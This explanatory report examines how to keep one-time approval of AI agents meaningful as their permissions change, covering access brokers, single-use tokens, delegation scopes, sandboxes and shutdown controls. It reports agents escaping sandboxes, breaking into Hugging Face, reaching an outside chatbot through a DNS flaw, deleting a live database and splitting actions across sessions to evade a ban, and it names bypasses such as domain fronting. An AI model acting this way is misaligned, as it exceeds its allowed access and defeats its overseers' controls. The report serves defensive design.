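1. **Propose:** The agent asks for a machine. The broker checks that the envelope allows this provider, purpose and type of machine, and records what the machine should be able to do.
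2. **Reserve:** The broker sets aside the money, so that another purchase can't spend it.
3. **Dispatch:** The broker saves the order and sends it to the provider with a unique key. If the connection fails, the broker retries with the same key, which keeps the retry from counting as a second order.
4. **Quarantine:** The provider delivers the machine. The broker locks its credentials in a vault that the agent can't open.
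5. **Resolve:** The broker reads the machine's actual settings from the provider, including its identity, its roles and the networks it can reach. It finds the administrator rights.
6. **Activate:** The broker compares those settings with the envelope. Administrator rights exceed it, so the machine stays in quarantine.

The company has now paid for a machine that its agent can't use. Zhu and Wang record payment, delivery and authority separately, so the system can represent this outcome without treating the payment as an error.

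If the machine had passed, the broker would have read the machine's settings again at activation, in case they had changed. The agent would then have received a handle, a reference that works only through the broker, instead of the credential itself. Each later use needs a single-use permit naming the exact action, target and recipient. The broker checks the rules again when it redeems the permit, so a permit prepared before a rule change won't work after the change.

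The activation stage also considers everything the agent already has. Suppose the envelope allows one worker at a time, and the agent signs up for four free workers under four account names. A budget limit wouldn't stop this, but the broker traces all four accounts to the same owner and activates only one worker. If the agent cancels a purchase, the money is returned but the credential may still work, so the broker keeps counting that credential until it has proof that nobody can use it.

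### Why a receipt can't settle the question

Zhu and Wang prove that no check can reliably decide whether to activate new access from the transaction record alone. The record contains who placed the order, with which service, for how much, under what authorisation, for what described item, and with what receipt. Suppose two orders have identical records, but one returns a read-only machine and the other a machine with administrator rights. A check based only on the record must give both the same answer. Accepting both lets in the administrator machine, and refusing both blocks the safe, read-only one.

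The proof leaves two options. The broker can inspect the access that was delivered, or the provider can guarantee an upper limit on what it will deliver. A company would be using the second option if it had its cloud provider enforce one low-privilege identity on every new machine, and it could then safely rely on the receipt.

To illustrate the proof, Zhu and Wang wrote six limited checks, such as one that uses only the amount and one that uses only the scope of a login token. Each check accepted all 60 test cases, 40 of which were unsafe. They deliberately gave every case a flawless transaction record, so the result doesn't show how often real payment or login systems let unsafe resources through.

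### Testing the broker

The 60 cases cover five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. Each kind has four benign cases and eight unsafe ones. In some unsafe cases, the provider delivers something stronger than the order described, a retry produces a duplicate, or the target of an action changes after the broker has issued a permit. Across 810 recorded events, the full system accepted all 20 benign cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, 5 during delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 60 cases.

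These cases used dummy credentials and no outside providers. Zhu and Wang also tested the broker on one computer with real containers, which are isolated packages of software. The broker created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, and inspected them again just before the start. All ten benign configurations ran, and none of the ten unsafe attempts caused an unauthorised start.

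In another 18 cases, test scripts sent tool calls through parts of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line agents. The two benign cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorised request to start a container. Because the calls were scripted, these cases did not test whether a language model could find a way around the broker.

Perfect scores are less impressive when the same people write the rules, the software and the test cases. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but they don't measure how well it would handle an attack its designers hadn't thought of.

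The guarantees also depend on several assumptions, most importantly that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. Zhu and Wang's tested setup excludes general shell commands, direct network access and unregistered tool servers, all of which coding agents commonly use. The broker must also receive authentic information from the provider and detect when two accounts belong to the same owner.

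The main assumption doesn't hold for the payments key in the invoice folder. The agent doesn't request the key from anyone, so the broker has nothing to quarantine. The broker could still stop a payment if the company made it the only route to the payments service. The six stages work better for connecting the mailbox, provided that the mail provider sends the access token to the broker and not to the agent.

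### Credentials that expire

A system issues a just-in-time credential when an agent needs it, and the credential expires soon afterwards. To find the missing purchase order, the invoice agent might get a token that can read one mailbox for ten minutes. If the token ends up in a log or a shared folder, whoever finds it the next day can't use it. A short expiry time would probably have made the stray token at PocketOS useless.

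An expiry time does not stop an agent from using outdated permissions within the ten minutes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a failure that OWASP, a software-security organisation, calls "workflow authorization drift". A procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old token. OWASP recommends limiting permissions by task and time, and checking authorisation again before each action.

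A token can be narrower still. *Bounded Agents* describes approval tokens that each cover one exact action. The system first gives the proposed action an impact score:

*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × reach + *w*₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights and a threshold. Suppose the three weights are equal and the threshold is 0.6. A supplier payment with factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.7, so it needs a token. A draft ledger entry with factors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.2, so it doesn't need one.

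The token contains a hash, a short code computed from the action, its target and its parameters. If a person approves a $4,800 payment to one supplier and the agent changes the amount or the account number, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. In tests, the software rejected expired tokens, tokens the agent had already used, and those presented with different parameters or in a different session.

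### Passing access to a sub-agent

When an agent delegates, the safest general rule is that authority may shrink but never grow. *Bounded Agents* expresses this by giving each agent a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the kinds of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope of its own role:

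*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both its own scope and its parent's, and it must obey the prohibitions from both. Suppose the invoice agent may read invoices, draft ledger entries and read a mailbox, and it starts a sub-agent whose role covers reading invoices and sending reminders to suppliers. While working for the invoice agent, the sub-agent can read invoices but can't send reminders, because its parent can't. Software outside both agents calculates the scope, so neither agent can enlarge it by asking for more.

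Some limits work as budgets. Each resource has a score for how much damage its misuse could cause, and the scores of the resources an agent uses add up toward a ceiling. A sub-agent starts with its parent's total, so an agent can't reset its budget by starting a sub-agent. If the ceiling is 1 and the parent's total is 0.6, the sub-agent can't use a resource scored 0.5, even if that resource is in its scope.

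*Bounded Agents* proves that, under these rules, the resources an agent can reach never increase from one delegation to the next. But a sub-agent whose role is as broad as its parent's gets everything the parent has, so somebody still has to define narrow roles. The proof also covers only calls that go through the controlling software. If the parent saves a payments key in a shared file, the sub-agent could use it over any unguarded connection.

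The rule was tested on 99 constructed delegation chains, each two to eight steps long. The software correctly allowed 23 of them and correctly refused the other 76.

Most of the paper's other experiments test the system's prohibited combinations and a check of each action against the user's stated task. One experiment simulated an attacker who already controlled the model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call. Across 609 pairings of tasks and attacks in four simulated workplaces, attempts to send data or money out succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the system, and none succeeded with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to destroy data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records.

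The system was much weaker against harmful actions that needed only one step. In a separate set of 510 such attacks, 60.4% succeeded, because each action was within the agent's scope and the software didn't check the action's details.

Rules for shrinking an agent's authority also don't cover how it should gain more. In *Bounded Agents*, an agent's scope can't widen during a session, so a user who connects a mailbox halfway through a task would have to start a new session. Starting a new session is risky because the software doesn't track the agent's actions across sessions. In a test, an agent got past the ban on reading confidential data and then sending messages by doing the two in separate sessions.

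Another system, Progent, handles changes of scope more flexibly. According to *Bounded Agents*, it automatically applies updates that narrow an agent's permissions but requires explicit approval for updates that widen them. A company could combine that rule with Zhu and Wang's inspection, so that whoever approves wider permissions knows what the agent will actually get.

### When something goes wrong higher up

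A sub-agent's credentials can remain valid after its parent has been taken over. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, address this by separating what an agent received from what it may use now. If *D* is the set of operations delegated to an agent and *E*(*t*) is the set it may perform at time *t*, then:

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

Suppose a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write to a ledger. A monitoring system then reports that A is behaving suspiciously. C's credentials haven't changed, but the company's policy may let C keep reading but refuse its next attempt to write. If A recovers, C can write again without new credentials, though it can never gain more access than the original delegation allowed.

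Problems can also start at the bottom of the chain, for example when C reads a malicious invoice. The software can then restrict the branch of work that depends on C and require a new check of B's related actions, while B's unrelated tasks continue. For serious cases, Khan and Syed propose a "jail" mode, in which the affected branch might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate. If a required report about an agent's condition is missing or too old, the software refuses the operation.

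Khan and Syed worked through example decisions on paper but ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that a comparison with existing systems is needed to show whether their design is better. The model also relies on another system to detect that A is compromised. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, their software would have kept permitting actions until somebody reported the early warning signs to it.

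Full revocation can go further than a temporary restriction. In Zhu and Wang's design, withdrawing a resource also disables everything the agent obtained through it. If the company revokes the cloud worker's access, any account the worker created with that access stops working too. But revocation affects only future actions, so neither design can recall an email or undo a completed payment.

### Tying an approval to a tool's definition

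A hash can also prevent an approval from carrying over to a changed tool. When the company approves a tool, its software records a hash of the tool's name, description, parameters and settings. Before each call, the software calculates the hash again. If the hashes differ, it blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new version. Cursor's fix for its 2025 flaw has a similar effect.

In Zhu and Wang's container trials, a broker accepted only a container whose contents matched a recorded hash, and approval to start it applied only to the exact settings the broker had inspected. When the testers changed a container's settings after approval, the broker refused to start it.

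Like Cursor's fix, the hash can't detect a change that the text-extraction supplier makes on its own servers. If the supplier allows it, the company could avoid this by running a fixed copy of the tool on its own machines. The hash could then cover the tool's code as well. The company would still need to inspect any machine that a cloud tool returns.

A hash is also too sensitive, because it changes whether the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in a tool's description or adds a power to delete files. If a supplier edits its descriptions every week, reviewers will probably start approving the changes without reading them. Software could compare the old and new definitions and send a person only the changes to parameters or permissions. But a language model may act on a tool's description, so a change of wording can matter too.

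### Authority that depends on evidence

All the checks so far compare the agent's access with rules that somebody has already approved. Shajari instead checks whether the reasons for the approval still hold. The company sets the maximum authority the agent can have and lists the evidence that justifies each part of it, such as test results. If the evidence stops applying, the agent loses the authority that depended on it, even if nobody has changed a permission.

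Shajari separates two ways in which a piece of evidence can fail. It may no longer be valid, perhaps because it has expired, or it may be valid but not apply to the present situation. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes both tests:

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and lets it place live orders. Prices then start to swing wildly. The test results are still valid for calm markets, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The software might restrict the agent to simulated trades under $1,000, with a person's approval. The agent hasn't changed, and it can place live orders again when markets calm down or new tests cover the new conditions.

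The invoice agent's approval might similarly rest on accuracy tests with a particular model and text-extraction tool. If the company learns that the supplier has replaced the tool, the tests no longer apply. The agent could still extract text for a person to check, but it could not create drafts until somebody reran the tests. This resembles the US government's ongoing authorization, except that software withdraws the authority during the task.

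Withdrawing authority must also stop actions that were approved but haven't yet been carried out. Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because it has the old epoch number. The agent can ask for permission again, but only under the new limit.

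The current version of this check is somewhat imprecise because it uses one number for all of an agent's authority. If the agent loses permission to trade one kind of share, every waiting order is treated as out of date, including orders the change doesn't affect.

Shajari built a prototype for trading and tested it with a simulated broker (a firm that carries out trades). The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. Shajari presents these results as evidence about one implementation in one field. The approach depends on somebody listing the assumptions behind each test. If nobody recorded that the trading tests assumed calm markets, a crash would not change the agent's authority.

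### The cost of checking

The checks take little time. In Zhu and Wang's tests, software on a laptop-class chip processed a complete case in a median of about 2 milliseconds. *Bounded Agents* reports that 99% of its decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. Neither figure includes network traffic, and Zhu and Wang's also excludes the time a provider takes to create a machine. Waiting for a person could take far longer than all of these.

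Lost work is a larger drawback. Across 949 pairings of tasks and attacks, the system in *Bounded Agents* lowered the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them. Allowing approvals removed almost all of the loss in the travel tasks, but the completion rate in the Slack tasks was still 13 points lower.

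Some outside systems can't support the checks. If a service shows a new password directly to the agent, the broker can't quarantine it. The company could place a gateway in front of the service so that the password won't work without the broker's permission. If that isn't possible, Zhu and Wang's rules exclude the service. A company that still needs it would have to accept the risk or keep the agent away from it.

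A similar problem arises when an agent's authority changes just as it acts. How well the software can prevent an out-of-date action depends on where it makes the final check, as Shajari sets out:

| Final check | Protection against out-of-date authority |
|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | None if the action is delayed |
| Just before a call to an outside provider | A short gap remains |
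| When the company's own system commits to the action | Strong up to that point, then dependent on the provider |
| At the provider, which refuses old version numbers | Lasts until the provider accepts the action |
| In the same database transaction as the change | Prevents an out-of-date change to that database |

Many outside services will probably allow only the first three. A gap of a few milliseconds hardly matters for an email, but for a large payment the company might prefer a bank that can hold the instruction until a final check.

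Writing the rules beforehand is the hardest burden to reduce. Because no general procedure can predict which permissions an agent will gain, Zhu and Wang's broker handles only types of resource that somebody has described in advance. The description must specify how to read the resource's real powers from the provider's data, and existing standards don't help much. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published items, drawn from four protocols for payments, shopping, agents and tools and from a benchmark on self-replicating AI, for the 39 pieces of information an activation decision needs. No item had them all, and about 99% of the entries were missing.

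The rules in *Bounded Agents* are shorter. Each simulated workplace needed three to seven forbidden pairs of actions and two to eight longer forbidden sequences. But when the tester removed one pair from the rules for a set of 544 data-theft attacks, the share that succeeded rose from zero to 39.9%. In the workplace tests, four of the 18 attacks that got through succeeded because no rule forbade reading followed by deleting.

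A company can spread this work over time by starting with a small envelope. For the invoice agent, it could describe one type of cloud worker and one type of mailbox access, and have the broker refuse everything else. Staff could then review what the agent was refused and decide whether to add it before the next task. The agent would fail some tasks in the meantime, and staff under pressure to process invoices might widen the envelope without repeating the tests that supported the original approval.

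## What does a sandbox keep fixed when permissions change?

With a sandbox, the company limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach before the task starts. The operating system or network blocks anything beyond those limits, whether or not the agent asks for access. A broker, by contrast, can check new access only if the request goes through it. If the sandbox's limits hold, a reviewer could assess them once and worry less about permissions that change within them.

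### Four layers of isolation

File limits control which folders a program can read or change. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces them, according to the *Sandboxing* page of Anthropic's manual. They also apply to any program that the agent's commands start, so the agent can't avoid them by running a script. File limits could keep the invoice agent away from a payments key in an employee's home folder, but the key in the example is in the invoice folder, which the agent has to read.

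Process or virtual-machine separation keeps the agent's programs apart from the rest of the computer. Separate processes still share the computer's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, so a program inside it has more to break through before it reaches the real computer. Either kind of separation protects the company when an agent runs code it has just written or downloaded. Neither affects the cloud worker, which runs on the provider's computers under whatever identity the provider gives it.

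A network allowlist names the sites and services that programs in the sandbox may contact. Claude Code enforces its list with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and blocks the rest. If the payments service isn't on the list, the invoice agent can read the key but can't use it from inside the sandbox. The agent might still send the key to the cloud worker and pay from there.

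A sandbox needs both file and network limits, as Anthropic argues in *Beyond permission prompts*. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret login keys it had read. An agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

An allowlist can't control what happens at an approved address. The invoice agent sends files to the text-extraction supplier's approved domain, and the supplier forwards copies from its own servers. The sandbox also can't control a mailbox at an approved mail service. Claude Code's standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish reading a message from emailing last month's invoices to a stranger.

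A company can also keep credentials outside the environment where the agent runs. The agent sends a request to a proxy, which checks it and adds the credential. The web version of Claude Code does this for Git, which many programmers use to store and share code. Each session runs in a cloud sandbox that doesn't contain the user's Git credentials, and the proxy attaches the real login token only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, also keeps credentials out of the environment that runs model-written code, according to AI News (2026).

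With this arrangement, an agent can't copy an approved key into its notes or give it to a sub-agent, but a sub-agent in the same environment may still be able to use the proxy. The company can move only the credentials it knows about, so the stray payments key would stay in the folder.

| Change to the invoice agent | Layers that can block it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A user connects a mailbox | Allowlist, if it excludes the mail service | Reading and sending through an approved mail service |
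| The supplier changes its tool | None | Whatever the supplier does with the invoices |
| The agent finds a payments key | File limits, if the key is in a blocked folder; allowlist, if it excludes the payments service | Reading a key in a folder the agent needs |
| The agent creates a cloud worker | Allowlist, if it excludes the cloud service | The worker's own files, network and identity |
| The agent starts a sub-agent | File limits, separation and the allowlist, if the sub-agent runs in the same sandbox; outside storage of credentials stops it from copying approved keys | Services that the sandbox lets both agents use |

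### What coding agents allow by default

As of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off until the user turned it on. When it is on, commands can change files only in the project folder and its subfolders, but they can read almost everything on the computer unless someone blocks more folders. A company that wants to keep the agent from reading keys left elsewhere on the computer has to change this default read access. When a command tries to contact a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once, or allow it permanently.

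Users can also widen the limits by adding writable folders in a settings file. If the sandbox makes a command fail, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and the user decides. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own file tools and any Model Context Protocol servers run directly on the user's computer, as Anthropic notes in a comparison of isolation methods. If a user connected a mailbox through one of these servers, the shell sandbox wouldn't restrict it. The other methods in the comparison put all of Claude Code, including these servers, inside the barrier, but the agent could still use any outside mail service that the barrier allowed.

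OpenAI's Codex has similar starting limits. Commands can normally write only to the task's folders, and Codex restricts network access by default. When the agent needs to exceed these limits, it asks permission for a specific action, and either the user or an automatic reviewer decides. Both products therefore let an agent go beyond its starting limits during a task without anyone reconsidering the company's original approval.

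### Does a sandbox reduce the number of prompts?

Anthropic, which makes the product it tested, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal testing. That figure doesn't measure harmful actions. A team that works with many outside services would probably see a smaller reduction in prompts, because more of its commands would run into the sandbox's limits.

The reduction in prompts also depends on a setting. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with the same file and network limits. One runs commands inside the sandbox without asking, while the other puts them through the usual permission checks. A company using the second mode could therefore see no fewer prompts. To remove them, it has to trust the limits enough to let commands run inside the sandbox without approval.

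Most of the Codex actions in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot stayed inside the sandbox, which is consistent with a large reduction in approval prompts. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue. The remaining prompts also deserve more attention, because many are requests to let the agent past a limit that the company may have relied on when it approved the agent.

### Can a fixed outer limit rescue one-time approval?

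A company could accept that an agent's permissions will change and approve the sandbox around it instead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Something outside the agent enforces the limit.
2. Nobody widens the limit during the task.
3. Every service the agent can reach inside the limit has limits of its own.

If all three are true, the reviewer can work out the most the agent could ever do and assess that once. The sandbox would provide the upper bound that permission-based classification needs.

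Suppose the company runs the invoice agent in a virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials. The model runs on the same machine, and the only data is a copy of last month's invoices. The agent saves its drafts in an output folder, and an accountant checks them before importing them into the ledger. Even if the agent installed ten new tools or started fifty sub-agents, none of them could pay anyone or email a stranger. As long as the agent can't escape the virtual machine, the worst outcome is bad drafts and wasted computing time. One approval would be enough for that task, however much the agent's permissions changed inside the machine.

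Enforcement of the sandbox is less certain than its settings may suggest. By default, Claude Code can continue without a sandbox, which would defeat the first premise, but a company can change a setting so that the commands fail instead. Anthropic also warns about domain fronting, in which a program names an approved domain but connects to a different one behind it. The proxy may allow the connection because it relies on the name the program gives. Giving the agent access to the local control channel for Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively gives it control of the computer that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

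Isolation has already failed, even where a company built it for models it knew might be dangerous. So if a supplier replaces the model with one much better at finding software flaws, the reviewer should reassess the sandbox even though its settings are the same.

The second premise conflicts with how people use coding agents. A user who permanently allows a domain in order to finish one task also allows it for later tasks. Administrators can have Claude Code refuse unlisted domains automatically and can turn off requests to run outside the sandbox. But users can still add writable folders that the company never listed, because Claude Code combines the folders in their settings with those in the company's. The company would have to control users' settings as well before it could treat the limit as fixed.

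If everything is locked and the invoice agent needs a supplier's website that isn't on the list, it has to leave that part of the task unfinished. The company could avoid this by approving hundreds of sites at the start, but each one might give the agent a way to send data out. The limit would then stay fixed, but it would be too wide for the reviewer to justify a low risk class.

The third premise causes the most trouble for an office agent, because the agent does most of its work through other services. According to Anthropic's manual, allowing all of github.com, for example, can create ways to leak data. The agent might need the site to download one public library, but it could also use it to publish private code. A cloud service is riskier still, because the invoice agent could stay inside a perfectly enforced sandbox and ask an approved provider to create a machine with administrator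 rights.

For services like these, the company also needs limits at the service itself. The mailbox token could allow reading but not sending, and the cloud account could allow new machines to have only a low-privilege identity. The reviewer would then assess the sandbox together with those limits, and would need to reassess them if the mailbox token later changed, even if the sandbox stayed the same.

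### What OpenAI changed after its 2026 incidents

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new network controls designed so that compromising a single job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. The company also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permissions that had stayed in force between jobs.

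By late October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, citing the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). In the training system, a sandbox now restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole group of computers off from the internet.

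OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers continually. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Such flaws are a good reason to repeat the tests, since a person who reviewed the settings once could easily have missed them.

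Another incident, on 20 September, showed that it can take hours to stop a model after someone notices a problem. An agent working on a training task that involved searching found a flaw in the set-up of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

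OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job. When the job next sends the model a request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because that software briefly stores the results of earlier checks. If Control Room fails, the model's output also stops.

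The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop the job, so stopping that quickly wouldn't have removed the long wait for a decision in September. OpenAI has addressed that delay separately, with software that automatically stops the job and alerts the security team if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to customers, and requires a safety review before each move to wider use. It also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company is still working towards a full safety case, which is a structured argument based on evidence.

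OpenAI does not rely mainly on isolation once a model has to work with live company systems. Staff use is the stage most like an ordinary company's use of an agent, and at that stage OpenAI takes the model out of the research sandbox. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more on tests of the model's behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring. As a general rule, OpenAI also requires staff who use Codex to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

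### What could an ordinary buyer demand?

A review before wider use is the easiest of these measures to copy, and the buyer can do it without the supplier's help. The company could first run the invoice agent on copied invoices, then let it write drafts in the live ledger, and connect a mailbox only after another review. Each stage should have a fixed list of services the agent can use, or the agent could gain the next stage's access early.

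Removing live internet access is practical for some agents. Most buyers use a model that runs on its supplier's servers, so their agents need at least that connection, and isolation doesn't reduce what they send to the model. But the invoice agent doesn't need the open web, so the company could allow connections only to the model, the ledger, the text-extraction service and the cloud provider, and limit what each service will do.

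A buyer could also ask for a central stop with a stated maximum delay. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Control Room covers the company's research work, while OpenAI's services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements. So the contract would need to specify a stop for the product the buyer uses. That stop should also cover sub-agents and cloud workers, because stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily end a program the agent has already started. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in seconds, so even a 35-second delay may be too long, and a buyer can't rely on a stop button to prevent that kind of damage.

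Few buyers could afford to have teams of frontier models attack their sandbox all year. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI's research models may also lack the safety training of released ones, so a company with an invoice agent may not need the same level of testing. The company could ask its supplier for recent test results and a new test after each major change to the model or sandbox.

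The company should still test its own settings, since the supplier doesn't know which folders and services the company has allowed. Each month, its security staff could put a fake payments key in the invoice folder, plant an instruction in a test invoice to use the key, and check whether the payment request leaves the sandbox. They could repeat the test whenever somebody adds a site to the allowlist.

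## How do the three classifications grade the same task?

The invoice agent's five changes allow a direct comparison, but each classification first needs a scale.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes five capability levels used at the oil company ExxonMobil. An agent at level C3 can reason, plan and call tools to finish a task that a person has defined. A C4 agent can complete an open-ended job given only a goal. The invoice agent is at C3.

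Permissions can be graded by how many of the three properties in Meta's rule of two the agent has. An agent with two is in the middle class, and an agent with all three is in the top class. For actions, a checker lets low-risk ones run, sends medium-risk ones to a person and blocks high-risk ones.

The table grades each change as if it were the only one, except that the sub-agent inherits the mailbox its parent gained.

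| Moment | Capability | Permissions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | C3: plans and calls tools for a defined task | Middle: untrusted text and private data | No grade, because nothing is about to run |
| A user connects a mailbox | C3: same model | Top: sending email adds the third property | No grade for the connection, which the user made; later, low for a reminder and high for 300 invoices to a stranger |
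| The supplier changes its tool | C3: same model | Middle: same permission to call the service | Low: the call looks the same |
| The agent finds a payments key | C3: same model | Middle until somebody discovers the key, then top | Low for reading the file, medium for a payment |
| The agent creates a cloud worker | C3: same model | Middle from the request; top once somebody inspects the machine | Low: the request doesn't name an identity |
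| The agent starts a sub-agent | C3, if it runs on the same model | Top: it inherits the mailbox | Low, if its task is only to read invoices |

The capability grade is the same in every row. Zheng and colleagues grade a group of agents as a whole, because several C3 sub-agents can form a C4 system. But the approval file already allowed for a sub-agent, so the original grade should have taken it into account.

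None of the grades changes when the supplier starts forwarding invoices to another firm. The agent belongs in the top class from then on, because each call sends private data to a firm nobody approved. Neither the permission list nor the call includes any information about the forwarding.

Permission grades can also change too late. The agent can make payments as soon as it reads the key, but its grade rises only when somebody discovers that it can. The cloud worker's grade also changes late, but this does no harm if a broker quarantines the machine until the inspection. The action checker grades the payment after the agent has the key but before any money moves.

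An action checker can catch excessive cloud access if the request shows it. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automatic reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action. The mismatch was visible because the agent chose the role, whereas the invoice agent's cloud worker got its administrator rights by default.

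Permission-based classification grades the sub-agent too high, keeping it in the top class even if it only reads ten invoices and never opens the mailbox. The company can correct this by giving the sub-agent access only to the invoices, which returns it to the middle class. Capability-based classification would grade the agent too high if a model update moved it to C4, since the agent would still only be drafting entries for an accountant to check.

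### Two of the reported incidents

A capability grade wouldn't have singled out the coding agent at PocketOS, because most current coding models can send a delete command. A permission inventory would have helped only if someone had searched the agent's files for tokens and checked what each one could do. An action checker would have had the best chance of catching the deletion, since deleting a storage volume is dangerous whichever token the agent uses.

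For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, capability was the most useful grade because it gave OpenAI a reason to doubt that the agents would stay within any list of permissions. Until somebody investigated, such a list would have shown little more than an isolated computer and a package store. An action checker could have graded the agents' commands only if the agents couldn't bypass it.

### How many decisions does each scheme need?

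As an invented example, suppose that in one month the invoice agent has one model update, 40 permission changes and 20,000 actions, and one person has 20 hours to review them. Reviewing the update takes eight hours, and each permission change takes 15 minutes.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. They took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action, whereas a careful check might take two minutes.

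According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a reviewer can check every item only if the number of items (*V*) multiplied by the time each one needs (*L*) is no more than the reviewer's available time (*C*), or *V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

| Scheme | Decisions | Time for each | Total time | Share one person can review in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 100% |
| Permissions | 40 | 15 minutes | 10 hours | 100% |
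| Actions, quick look | 20,000 | 8 seconds | 44 hours | 45% |
| Actions, careful check | 20,000 | 2 minutes | 667 hours | 3% |

The quick look is also unreliable. Yan's participants blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A reviewer who checked a random 45% of the month's actions at that pace and accuracy would stop about 27% of the unwanted ones. A trained reviewer might do better, since Yan's participants had no professional software background and nothing of their own at risk. On the other hand, they had to review only 18 actions rather than 9,000.

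Setting rules in advance may not save much work. Yan asked another 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of those decisions for later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter. They also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain.

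### The case for deciding once

A single approval has one signer, so everyone knows whose decision to examine after an accident. If forty people each approve one grant, each can say theirs was harmless.

But one signature is of limited use if the agent has changed since. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a record of each deployed agent that lists its accountable owner, model version, tools, credentials, delegation rules and when that configuration was in force. The same owner could remain responsible through all forty changes, and an investigator could see which configuration was running when the harm occurred.

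Suppliers also benefit from a single decision, because they have to price their testing and paperwork before they bid, which they can't do if any new mailbox might reopen the whole assessment. The contract can solve much of this by specifying which events require a review and who pays for it. For example, the supplier might pay for new tests after it changes the model, while the buyer pays to test any connector it adds. Capping the number of supplier tests each year would make the cost more predictable.

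Grading agents at purchase is useful for comparing bids, because a buyer can test two competing agents with the same three tools and the same invoices. But the grade shouldn't automatically still apply once the winning agent has a mailbox. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* accepts a supplier's assessment as evidence but requires a separate profile for each deployed combination, because the setting and the way the parts work together can change how an agent fails.

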